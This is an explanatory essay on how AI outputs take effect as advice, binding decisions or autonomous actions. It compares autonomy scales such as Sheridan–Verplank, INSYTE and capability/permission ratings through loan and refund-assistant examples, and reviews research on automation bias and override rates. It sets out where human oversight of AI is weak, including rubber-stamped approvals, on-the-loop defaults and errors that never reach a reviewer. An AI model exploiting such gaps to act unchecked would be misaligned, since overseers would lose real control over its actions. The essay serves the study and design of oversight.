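# Advisory, authoritative and agentic AI: telling apart systems that inform, decide and act

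## Three ways an AI output can take effect

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes in data and produces an output, which may be a probability, a recommended treatment, a block of computer code or an order to buy shares. The output changes nothing until a person or a machine acts on it. In an advisory role, a person considers the output along with whatever else they know, then decides. In an authoritative role, an organisation treats the output as the decision. In an agentic role, the system carries out what it computes, spending money or altering records before anyone has looked. No standard fixes these terms. The distinction matters because a mistake does different damage in each role, and different people are in a position to catch it.

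### One loan model in three places

Imagine a bank that uses a model to estimate how likely loan applicants are to default, or fail to repay. The model gives one applicant, who wants to borrow $8,000, a 23% chance of default.

At a branch, a loan officer sees the 23% on a screen beside the applicant's payslips. The officer also knows that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month, which was not in the model's data. The officer decides that 23% is too high and grants the loan. The path to effect is the series of steps, including any human ones, between an AI output and its consequence in the world. Here it runs from the score to the officer's judgement, then to a contract and a payment. If the officer had not acted, the score would have had no effect.

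On the bank's website, by contrast, the credit department has set a rule that refuses anyone above 20%, so the same applicant, with the same 23%, gets no loan. Even if an employee copies the result into a letter and signs it, that employee decides nothing, because they have no authority to write a different letter and have never opened the applicant's file.

In the bank's phone app, the software compares the score with the cut-off, draws up the contract and instructs the payment system, with no letter for anyone to sign. A second applicant, whose score is 6%, receives the $8,000 within a minute. People chose the cut-off and gave the software access to the payment system, but nobody approved this particular loan.

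The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions of AI many governments borrow, describes the same chain in general terms in its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022). It calls whatever acts on the output an "actuator", which may be a human or a machine. Real chains are often longer than the bank's. According to *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026), a paper on automated decision systems, most deployments are pipelines in which several models provide outputs to different people at different stages, so several models may score one applicant and several people may review the case.

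An output is *advisory* when it has no effect until a person who can judge it and is free to reject it decides what to do. The branch officer is such a person. An output is *authoritative* when it determines what other people get, owe or may do without an independent human decision. The website's score is authoritative because the employee who signs the letters can neither judge it nor reject it. A badly wrong score is still authoritative, because the applicant is refused all the same. A system is *agentic* when it can commit resources without a human approving each commitment. Committing resources includes spending money, using computing power, sending messages, changing records and creating obligations outside the system. The phone app is agentic because it makes the payment, whether or not it plans anything or pursues an open-ended goal.

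### Two separate questions

"Authoritative" refers to whose position the output settles and "agentic" to who commits the resources, so the three terms are not successive levels with agentic at the top. The two are easy to confuse in the phone app, which settles the applicant's position and pays out the bank's money in the same minute, but many systems do only one of these.

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to rule on eligibility and treats each ruling as final, but staff stop or start the payments themselves. The software determines what a claimant will live on next month without moving any money. A trading algorithm does the reverse. It may spend millions of its owner's money in an afternoon, but it does not rule on anyone's entitlements, because the people on the other side of each trade chose to offer their shares at that price.

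| | People approve each commitment of resources | The system commits resources without approval of each |
|---|---|---|
| **The output does not settle other people's position** | Advisory: a code suggestion that a programmer reads and then accepts or discards | Agentic: a trading algorithm that places orders with its owner's money |
| **The output settles what other people get, owe or may do** | Authoritative: a benefit-eligibility ruling that staff carry out without reconsidering it | Authoritative and agentic: a system that suspends a customer's account and seizes the balance |

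The bottom right-hand cell includes ordinary systems, such as the fraud-detection software mentioned in the OECD's framework, which freezes a bank account when it detects a suspicious pattern. A freeze takes nothing from the customer permanently, but it determines what the customer may do with the money while it lasts, and it changes a record without anyone's approval.

A system can move between cells more easily than it appears from the table. If the benefits agency lets its software send the refusal letters, the system moves one cell to the right because it now sends messages on its own, though the claimant's position doesn't change. A system can also move down the table without any change to its code. If a manager tells loan officers to always follow the score, an advisory output becomes authoritative.

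In the eligibility ruling, people perform every action, but no person has decided the claim. The ruling therefore has no obvious place in a simple split between advising and acting. *Two models for agentic AI* (2025), an opinion piece in The Japan Times, for example, contrasts "AI as adviser", which leaves the human in control, with "autonomous AI", which takes control.

### In the loop and on the loop

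Discussions of human control usually distinguish between a human *in the loop*, who must approve an effect before it occurs, and a human *on the loop*, who watches and can intervene but whose approval isn't needed. If the human does nothing, the system waits in the first case and proceeds in the second. The OECD's framework makes the same distinction, in that the system acts if a human in the loop agrees, or unless a human on the loop vetoes. The framework adds a level below these, where the system cannot act at all, and one above, where no human takes part. Graded scales of this sort have a long history in aviation.

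Neither phrase settles which role an output has. A system that makes payments with a human on the loop is agentic, however attentive the person watching, because each payment goes out without approval. Having a human in the loop is necessary for an output to be advisory, but it isn't sufficient. The employee who signs the website's refusal letters is literally in the loop, because no letter goes out without a signature, but the score is still authoritative. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* argues that how the loop is structured matters more than whether a human is in it. The paper says that some settings call for full automation, where the model and the human have the same information and errors have serious consequences, while others call for predictions that people can interpret and that show their uncertainty.

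### The role belongs to the deployment

The bank used the same model, with the same parameters, in the branch, on the website and in the app, and the output was 23% each time. Whether a model is advisory therefore depends on what the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, has connected it to. A single product can also fall into more than one category. A banking app might suggest a savings plan (advisory), refuse an overdraft (authoritative) and pay the electricity bill (agentic).

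Some developers deliberately build in this separation. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) presents a model that answers YES, NO or TBD, where TBD marks a case for human review or some other fallback. The model itself executes nothing. A deployer can act on every answer, act only on answers above a chosen confidence margin, or send all TBD cases to a person. One deployer might close a case whenever the model answers NO, while another might show that answer to a caseworker as one piece of evidence. The model's designers do not try to specify its role, which they could not know in advance.

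The OECD ran into the same difficulty when it tested its framework, with credit scoring as one of its worked examples. The full report gives the credit-scoring system "low" autonomy, meaning a human in the loop. The slides for the launch, OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), give it "medium", with a human on the loop. The difference is large for an applicant, because in the first case an employee must agree before anything happens, while in the second the result stands unless an employee objects. The ratings probably differ because "a credit-scoring system" does not specify how the output takes effect, so each group of classifiers had to imagine it.

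Outside raters did no better. In the OECD's survey, 26 people classified the credit-scoring system in full, choosing among three levels of autonomy, and no more than half chose any one level. Raters agreed strongly on autonomy for only one of the survey's seven systems, AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. However, in a separate test that the OECD (2022) reported, a majority of raters classified autonomy correctly for all but two of the systems. The OECD concluded that its framework suits specific applications better than generic systems, and noted that nearly all the answers about GPT-3, a text-generating model from OpenAI, depended on the application.

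The launch slides rated GPT-3 low on autonomy because a human had to do something with its text. That fairly described how people used such models in 2022. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now describes AI agents that work for hours, manage email and calendars, and shop for goods. The underlying models have become far more capable, but that alone would only have produced better text for a human to use. Someone also had to connect them to a mailbox and a means of payment. In *Mind the Gap*, a survey of eleven legal and policy frameworks, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, whereas a smaller, older model that runs in a loop with write access to a database has a great deal.

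### Competing definitions of an agent

Most people who write about AI agents mean something narrower than a system that can commit resources. They mean software that receives a goal, works out the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. Beyond that, their definitions differ. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two from developers. OpenAI defines agents by the result for the user, as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them by what controls the process, as systems in which large language models, the text-generating programs behind modern chatbots, direct their own processes and tool use.

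*Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares industry definitions of AI agents on seven features, including memory, planning, learning and reliance on a language model. Autonomy is the only feature that all the definitions require. The companies still disagree about chatbots, which IBM and OpenAI exclude but McKinsey calls rudimentary agents.

Public bodies and researchers spread out just as widely:

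- *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) counts any compound software that includes an AI model and takes actions within an environment. Clicking a button on the user's behalf is enough.
- Singapore's governance framework, which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes, concedes that there is no consensus but lists independent planning and action over several steps as common features.
- *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, asks for a language model that keeps a persistent state, makes multi-step plans, calls on external tools and acts without approval of each step.
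- OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* separates "AI agents" from "agentic AI" and generally reserves the second term for several agents working together. Osmond and Jego reject a similar rule from the European Data Protection Supervisor, on the ground that one system with tools and a goal already qualifies.

The resource test departs from the usual picture of agentic AI because it counts even very simple programs as agentic. One such program has a single instruction, to sell 500 shares if the price falls below $40. The owner switches it on and leaves for a week, the price drops, and the program sells. It is agentic because it has disposed of the owner's property without anyone approving the sale. Yet it has no language model and no plan, and *ASTELD*'s definition expressly excludes traditional automation of this kind. It probably doesn't count as AI under European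 Union law either, because the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only follows rules written by humans.

A coding assistant may break a task into twenty steps and revise its plan when a test fails, but still stop for the programmer's approval before every command. As long as that approval is required each time, the assistant puts nothing into effect on its own, even though many people would call it an agent.

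A fair objection to the resource test is that it is too broad. An out-of-office reply, for example, would count as agentic because it sends messages without approval. The test also ignores what is new about systems that plan. Their owners cannot list in advance the steps they will take, whereas the owner of the share-selling program knows exactly what it will do, though not when. Planning therefore makes a system much harder to predict, and anyone assessing a system should ask about it separately.

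Even so, the resource test has two advantages. A deployer can check it by looking at account credentials and spending limits, whereas even the people writing the definitions cannot agree on whether a program really "plans". Electronic commerce law has also long relied on a very similar test. Since 2000, the U.S. Code has defined an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates an action or responds to records without an individual's review at the time. The definition does not mention goals or planning. The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), the United Nations trade-law commission's template for national legislation, covers systems that can act without the necessary review of a natural person, whether deterministic or not. It attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties to the contract have agreed on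 another procedure. So the share-selling program binds its owner just as a far more sophisticated one would.

Recent AI policy uses both ideas. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent in the usual way, as a generative model with software that gives it tools, but it limits its questions to systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", which comes close to asking what the system can commit.

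The line between advisory and authoritative has even less official support. The EU's definition of an AI system lists "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as possible outputs without distinguishing between them. The Commission's non-binding guidelines do separate recommendations from decisions. When a recruitment system proposes a candidate, its output is a recommendation if humans will evaluate it and a decision if it is applied automatically. This matches the difference between the bank's branch and its phone app. It fits the website less well, because an employee signs each letter there, and the guidelines tie a decision to a process without any human intervention. In disputes over credit scores, courts have had to consider whether a signature like that is enough to make the decision a human one.

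## Existing scales of automation and autonomy

*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) traces the earliest scale for grading the division of work between people and machines to factory floors in the 1950s. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and ranked ten ways of dividing a task between an operator and a computer. The book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* presents these ten levels as an answer to the view, common at the time, that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, but Sheridan and Verplank had never intended to provide it.

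Later schemes also measure how much a person still does, and most of them do it well. They are much weaker on whether an output binds somebody else. To see this, imagine a shoe retailer with an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, applies the returns policy and drafts replies, and it can pay money back to a card. The retailer handles three kinds of claim differently:

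- Small refunds, up to $50: the assistant pays the customer and sends the reply. A supervisor receives a list of payments every evening.
- Large refunds, above $50: the supervisor sees the draft beside the order and can change the amount, reject the refund or release it. On release, the software makes the payment.
- Refusals, for customers who write after the 30-day return window: the assistant only drafts the letter. A clerk copies it into an email and sends it, but cannot open the order and has instructions to change nothing.

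The small refunds are agentic and authoritative, because the assistant pays out the retailer's money without approval and decides how much the customer gets. The large refunds are advisory, because the supervisor can judge each draft and reject it. The refusals are authoritative, even though a person sends every one.

### The ten levels

*Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reprints the levels in a wording that dates from 2000. In condensed form:

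| Level | What the computer does | What must happen before an action takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The person chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The person chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The person accepts it and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | The person approves |
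| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a limited time for a veto | Nobody objects in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Nothing |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Nothing |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Nothing |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

Up to level 4, the computer advises by offering options, and the person carries out the one they choose. From level 5 the computer carries out the action, but at level 5 it still waits for the person's approval, which keeps the human in the loop. At level 6 it no longer waits for approval and the human is only on the loop, so this is the level at which a system becomes agentic.

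The lower of these boundaries depends on the edition. *Discovering the Sweet Spot* says that at the lowest levels of the 1978 original, the person does everything up to execution, which the computer then handles. That makes sense for an undersea arm, which no operator can move by hand. Because the machine carries out the action even at the bottom of the original scale, the lower levels differ mostly in who decides.

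*You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a survey of 448 software developers, uses a five-level scale that combines who decides with who acts. The AI starts to act at level 3 and to decide at level 4. In 74% of the 1,535 responses, developers stopped at level 3 or below, where a person still decides.

On the ten-level scale, the retailer's small refunds score 7, because the supervisor receives the list without having to ask for it. If the assistant held each payment for half an hour so that the supervisor could cancel it, these refunds would score 6. The large refunds score 5. The refusals score 4, because the assistant suggests one letter and a person sends it. On this scale, the refusals are therefore the least automated of the three, even though no person decides them.

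*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) raises a different objection, that on a single scale more automation always means less human control. It proposes a separate axis for each and urges designers to aim high on both. The retailer could do this by lowering its $50 limit to $20 and giving the supervisor a button that freezes all payments. Staff would have more control, but any refund the assistant still paid without approval would score 7 as before.

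### Four stages, each with its own level

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Christopher Wickens and Thomas Sheridan divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation. Porter and colleagues describe the aim as helping designers choose how much to automate each function. They note that a European air traffic programme later gave each function its own numbered levels.

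In the refund assistant, the first two stages are highly automated for every claim, because the software reads the email, fetches the order, checks the dates and works out the amount. This matters even for large refunds, where the supervisor makes the final decision, because if the assistant fetches the wrong order, the supervisor sees that order beside the draft and may have no reason to doubt it.

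The claims differ at the last two stages. For small refunds, the software selects the decision and carries it out. For large refunds, the software proposes a decision, the supervisor makes the final decision, and the software pays. For refusals, the software selects the decision and a person carries it out. No single scale has a natural place for this last arrangement. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, for example, an AI gains the power to act one level before the power to decide, so no level fits a machine that decides while a person carries out the decision.

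The four stages therefore capture the difference between authoritative and agentic AI better than the ten levels do. The benefits agency's eligibility ruling, for instance, scores high on decision and low on action. But a high decision score shows only that the software selected an option, and a trading algorithm would score just as high. Porter and colleagues add that such schemes describe only the machine, not the complexity of its task and surroundings.

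### What the user can still do

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

| Level | User's role | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan and direct the work, call on the agent for help, approve its suggestions before it acts |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit the plan and the agent's work, divide up tasks, take over at any point |
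| 3 | Consultant | Give feedback, request changes and pause the agent, usually without editing its work or taking over |
| 4 | Approver | Approve or reject consequential actions, supply passwords, specify beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Read the activity log and switch the agent off |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" mainly argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Its example keeps the model, tools, computer and request the same at every level. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent does most of the work but asks which parts of the literature deserve a closer look. A level 4 agent picks a format for the report and asks the user only for a yes or no, and a level 5 agent delivers the report without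 consulting the user.

The example is hypothetical, but a developer can always make a capable agent stop and ask. A developer can also leave a weak agent to run unattended, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept this for simple, well-defined tasks. On longer tasks, though, small errors compound when nobody intervenes, so capability still limits which levels of autonomy are sensible.

They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends partly on the available tools. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. In the retailer's case, removing the assistant's access to the payment system would lower its agency, while requiring approval for every refund would lower its autonomy. Either change would stop it from paying customers by itself.

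The test they propose for measuring autonomy also partly measures capability. They suggest giving an agent a set of tasks with no help, then adding user involvement round by round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least involvement that suffices determines its level, so an agent designed to consult its user and an agent too weak to finish alone could both be placed at level 3.

The refund assistant as a whole is at level 4. Its $50 threshold is the kind of condition for approval that the scheme requires at that level, so the assistant can make small payments without approval and large ones with it and still be at level 4. The level doesn't depend on how carefully approvers review what they approve, although the paper lists meaningless rubber-stamping among its open problems.

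All this assumes the user is the retailer's staff. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is arguably the customer who writes in for a refund. The customer cannot approve anything, read the log or switch the assistant off, and so has even less power than an observer. The five roles suit agents that work for their users, but none describes a person subject to someone else's agent.

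### What a system can do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil take the distinction between capability and autonomy further by rating each on its own scale. They compare an AI system to an employee who can do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval. They think the five user roles describe human involvement clearly but give organisations no procedure for assessing an agent's abilities or the consequences of a given level.

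| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result on request | Perform single, local tasks on request |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | Recommend, while people carry everything out |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that people define | Act under supervision, with approval, reversibility or other safeguards |
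| 4 | Work out and complete an open-ended workflow from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Run an entire operation independently | Act within authorised policies, without routine human intervention |

Reviewers first rate a system's capability, which sets the highest permission level it can have, so a C3 system can go no higher than A3. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they choose a lower one. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the application.

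Zheng and colleagues report two systems in use, both with less permission than their capability would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It rates C4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt downstream data. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but only gives advice, at A2, because a company cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment after installing it in a well. These cases show that engineers can apply the scheme, but not that it prevents accidents, since Zheng and colleagues applied it to their own company's systems and leave a wider evaluation to future work.

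The refund assistant rates C3, since it uses tools to complete a task that the retailer has defined. The refusals are A2, because a person sends them. The large refunds are A3, and the small ones probably are too. Level A3 covers actions with human approval, but also unapproved actions that are reversible or have some other safeguard. The $50 limit might count as such a safeguard. A stricter reviewer would place the small refunds at A4, which a C3 system may not have. If the more lenient reading is right, A3 includes refunds paid with and without approval, so the rating alone does not show whether a refund needs approval.

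Tying permission to capability also causes problems for the least capable systems. The simple share-selling program does no reasoning, so it would rate C1 at most, which caps it at A1. Agents at A1 never initiate an action, but this program sells shares without being asked. Zheng and colleagues say that an organisation may give a less capable system more freedom within a narrow scope, but their table of caps doesn't allow this. The program may fall outside their definition of an agent, which requires reasoning and planning.

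A permission rating also describes what an organisation has authorised, which may differ from what the software can access. If the retailer rates its assistant A2 but leaves it connected to the payment system, the assistant can still send money.

### A profile in place of a ladder

Porter and colleagues reject the use of a single scale of levels. They point out that the same number means different things in different industries. A level 3 car has a human ready to take over, but a level 3 ship, on one maritime scale, does not. Car companies use labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because the official levels are too coarse. A low level can also make a system look safe when something else, such as a fast-changing environment, makes it hard to supervise.

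Their alternative, INSYTE, rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight axes and plots the scores on a radar chart. With six levels per axis, there are 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible profiles. The scores below are one plausible rating of the refund assistant.

| Axis | What a high score means | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Designers gave few explicit rules for reaching the objective | 4: a language model that learned mostly from unlabelled text |
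| Adaptiveness | The system copes with uncertainty and change | 2: prepared responses to known problems, such as a missing order number |
| Breadth | It performs many types of task | 2: a few types |
| Depth | Its tasks have many complex steps | 1: a few routine steps |
| Environmental diversity | Its surroundings contain many kinds of things that interact | 3: few kinds, many interactions |
| Environmental dynamism | Its surroundings change often, fast and greatly | 2: frequent but small changes |
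| Independence from intervention | It works without human action | Small refunds 4, large refunds 1, refusals 2 |
| Independence from oversight | It works without human monitoring | Small refunds 4, large refunds 0, refusals 0 |

The last two axes separate helping a system from monitoring it, which most scales combine. A system may need almost no help but constant monitoring, for example because a law requires it.

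The intervention axis also comes closest to distinguishing advisory from authoritative systems, because it separates a system that only informs a human decision from one that directs it. The refusals therefore score 2 and the large refunds 1. However, the distinction is small, and the paper numbers it inconsistently. The table of levels places informing at 1 and directing at 2, while the accompanying text places them at 2 and 3. The oversight axis does not distinguish the two cases, because a person sees every letter and every large refund before it goes out. A rater could not tell that this monitoring is worthless without knowing that the clerk cannot open the order.

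Sixteen people who develop, use or assess AI systems, half of them in healthcare, tried INSYTE on systems they chose. Fifteen thought it could be useful in their work. They were less sure that it would help settle legal liability, and none of them was a lawyer. The questionnaire covered how easy and useful they found INSYTE, so the results do not show whether two people would give the same system the same profile, which the OECD's raters had great trouble doing.

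One participant asked whether the user of a clinical decision tool counts as part of the system. The answer could change a score. For example, if the retailer counts its clerk as part of the refund system, the refusals go out with no outside intervention, and their score on that axis rises from 2 to 5.

Porter and colleagues concede that each axis is continuous and that they divided it into levels for convenience. Some researchers would go further and replace categories with continuous tracking.

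### The missing customer

Side by side, the schemes disagree about which claims are the most automated:

| Scheme | Small refunds | Large refunds | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Four stages: decision, then action | Software decides, software pays | Supervisor decides, software pays | Software decides, clerk sends |
| Five user roles | 4 (approver), for the whole product | 4 | 4 |
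| Capability and permission | C3, A3 | C3, A3 | C3, A2 |
| INSYTE: intervention, then oversight | 4, 4 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| The three roles | Agentic and authoritative | Advisory | Authoritative |

The large refunds are the only claims that a person decides. But they rank as more automated than the refusals on both the ten levels and the permission scale, because software makes the payment while a clerk sends the refusal letter. A manager could therefore accurately cite the refusals' low automation score to reassure customers that people handle their complaints.

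The four stages and INSYTE avoid this mistake, but neither measures the effect on the customer. Suppose the retailer also lets the assistant reorder packing tape when stocks run low, for up to $50 a time, and adds the orders to the supervisor's evening list. Like the small refunds, the tape orders score 7 on the ten levels. The software still decides and acts, the product stays at level 4 for its user, the rating remains C3 and A3, and the INSYTE profile barely changes. The retailer bears the loss if the assistant orders the wrong tape, but a customer loses $25 if it refunds $15 where the policy promises $40, and the supervisor may see nothing unusual on the evening list.

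This omission is partly deliberate. Porter and colleagues treat schemes that classify systems by risk, or by their effect on human values, as a separate family from those based on autonomy. Reviewers using the ExxonMobil procedure do weigh potential harm before they set the permitted level, so the retailer might well end up with a lower level for refunds than for tape. But the retailer might also choose a low level to protect its own database, and someone who sees only "A2" cannot tell whether the company was protecting its customers or itself.

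## How recommendations shape the human decision

If the shoe retailer's supervisor releases 400 drafts of large refunds in a month and rejects two, we can't tell from those numbers whether the supervisor read carefully and the assistant was good, or the supervisor stopped reading in the first week.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence should lead one to reject it. Psychologists have studied it since long before language models, mostly in aviation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. A deployer has some control over all three, and can therefore push a reviewer towards agreement without ordering it.

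### How the screen steers the supervisor

A customer returns a pair of boots with a broken zip and asks for her $120 back. The retailer's policy gives a full refund for faults and half for ordinary wear. The assistant mistakes the broken zip for wear and drafts a refund of $60.

The supervisor can catch this only if the draft reaches the screen. If the retailer shows the supervisor only the drafts that the assistant marks as doubtful, and the draft about the boots is not marked, the $60 goes out without any human decision. The problem is milder if the supervisor sees every draft but the assistant highlights only some. People then tend to make *errors of omission*, overlooking a problem because the machine did not point it out. (Following wrong advice is an *error of commission*.) *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which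 ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The experimenters had deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop in ordinary screening could be much smaller.

The screen also lists the options. If it offers only "release $60" and "reject", a supervisor who would have paid $120 without the prompt has to think of that option without help. AI advice also seems to discourage people from answering "I don't know". In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice became less willing to give that answer, even though the advice was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy. The experimenters chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so the effect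 of mostly reliable advice remains untested.

The order in which supervisors see information can affect their decisions. A supervisor who reads a draft reply that mentions wear before reading the customer's email may look for signs of wear in the email. Defaults have a stronger effect. If the system sends drafts at 5 p.m. unless someone stops them, a supervisor who runs out of time in effect approves everything left in the queue. The supervisor is then "on the loop", able to intervene, rather than "in the loop", where each reply needs their approval.

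The assistant might display "94% confident" next to the draft. The number helps only if about 94% of the drafts with that label are right, which the supervisor can't check from one case. Even an accurate number can make the supervisor less likely to catch errors. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice from language models, points out that when a system is very accurate, its remaining errors can be more likely to go unnoticed because users stop expecting them.

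Time pressure and the effort of making changes also encourage the supervisor to accept drafts. At 60 drafts an hour, the supervisor has a minute for each, and *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and time limits among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. Releasing the boots draft takes one click, while changing it means opening the order, finding the photograph of the zip and perhaps explaining the change to a manager. Similarly, a programmer who refuses a coding agent's command must work out what to do instead. Disagreement can also carry a personal risk. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a right one. The doctor faces legal risk either way, but the retailer's supervisor probably risks more blame by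 changing a draft than by releasing it, because a bad draft would be seen as the assistant's mistake.

### Counting overrides

The *override rate* is the share of machine recommendations that a reviewer does not follow. It is the obvious check on a reviewer and is easy to collect, but it is not very informative on its own. Two other measures matter more. The *share of machine errors caught* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer replaces with right decisions. The *change from unaided judgement* is the difference between how well the reviewer decides with the machine and without it.

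In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, the retailer must either grant or refuse each one, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer. The assistant is wrong about 100 claims. The supervisor overrides 30 recommendations, 20 of them correctly.

| | Supervisor follows | Supervisor overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | 890 right decisions | 10 new errors | 900 |
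| **Recommendation is wrong** | 80 errors remain | 20 errors caught | 100 |
| **Total** | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The supervisor reads 1,000 claims and overrides the assistant's recommendation on 3% of them, or 30 claims. Twenty of these overrides correct one of the assistant's 100 errors, and the other 10 introduce new errors. Reviewing every claim therefore reduces the number of errors only from 100 to 90.

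The table doesn't show whether the advice helped the supervisor. The advice prevented 60 errors if the supervisor alone would have made 150, but added 30 if the supervisor alone would have made only 60. The retailer can find out only by having the supervisor decide some claims without a draft.

The table shows that the supervisor was still making decisions, which an auditor who saw only the 97% agreement might miss. Since one in ten recommendations is wrong, a supervisor who overrode 30 claims at random would catch about three wrong recommendations. This supervisor caught 20. High agreement can even arise without any influence. If a machine is right 99% of the time, a person is right 98% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 97% of yes-or-no cases even if the person never sees the machine's recommendations.

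The 97% agreement rate is worrying because the assistant was wrong in 10% of cases, so a perfect reviewer would have agreed with it only 90% of the time. If the assistant had been wrong in 3% of cases, a perfect reviewer would have agreed 97% of the time. Interpreting an override rate therefore requires an estimate of how often the machine is wrong, which many deployers do not have.

The choice of denominator can also make a reviewer look better or worse. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology. In 32 observations (0.6%), pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's output, and only 12 (0.2%) met the strict definition of adopting an AI error. Both encouraging figures are shares of all observations, including those where the AI was right. By the same method, the supervisor's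 80 missed errors are 8% of claims, which sounds far better than missing 80% of the assistant's mistakes.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The simplest way to measure how many errors people catch is to plant wrong advice. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected by wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

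No patient's care depended on these readings, and real products are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The experiment also compares good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same scans without advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw a language-model assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong.

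To see what lies behind the average, Chanda and colleagues looked separately at the two situations in which advice can change the result:

- The physician was wrong and the assistant was right. Physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 such cases, or 64.3%.
- The physician was right and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 31 of 48 such cases, or 64.6%.

Someone who always copied the assistant would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. These physicians clearly did neither and were still deciding for themselves, but they gave up about a third of the correct answers that the assistant contradicted.

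Physicians kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the assistant's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The numbers are small, and the sources were not randomly assigned. Physicians who were already half persuaded by the wrong answer may have been more willing to see support for it in the sources, so the perceived support may be a result of the persuasion rather than its cause.

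Members of the public seem easier to mislead. In the experiments in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people consult an AI assistant that sometimes gave faulty answers. Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that 1,372 participants accepted the faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, close to the supervisor's 20% in the illustration. In one experiment, half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the time limit lowered accuracy, but people relied heavily on the assistant with or without it. Incentives improved overall performance, but faulty advice still did harm. People who enjoy hard thinking rejected more of the faulty advice.

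Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to an AI system for some and to a human expert for others. The advice impaired both groups' diagnoses to a similar extent. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the way people treat advice from any source when they are unsure.

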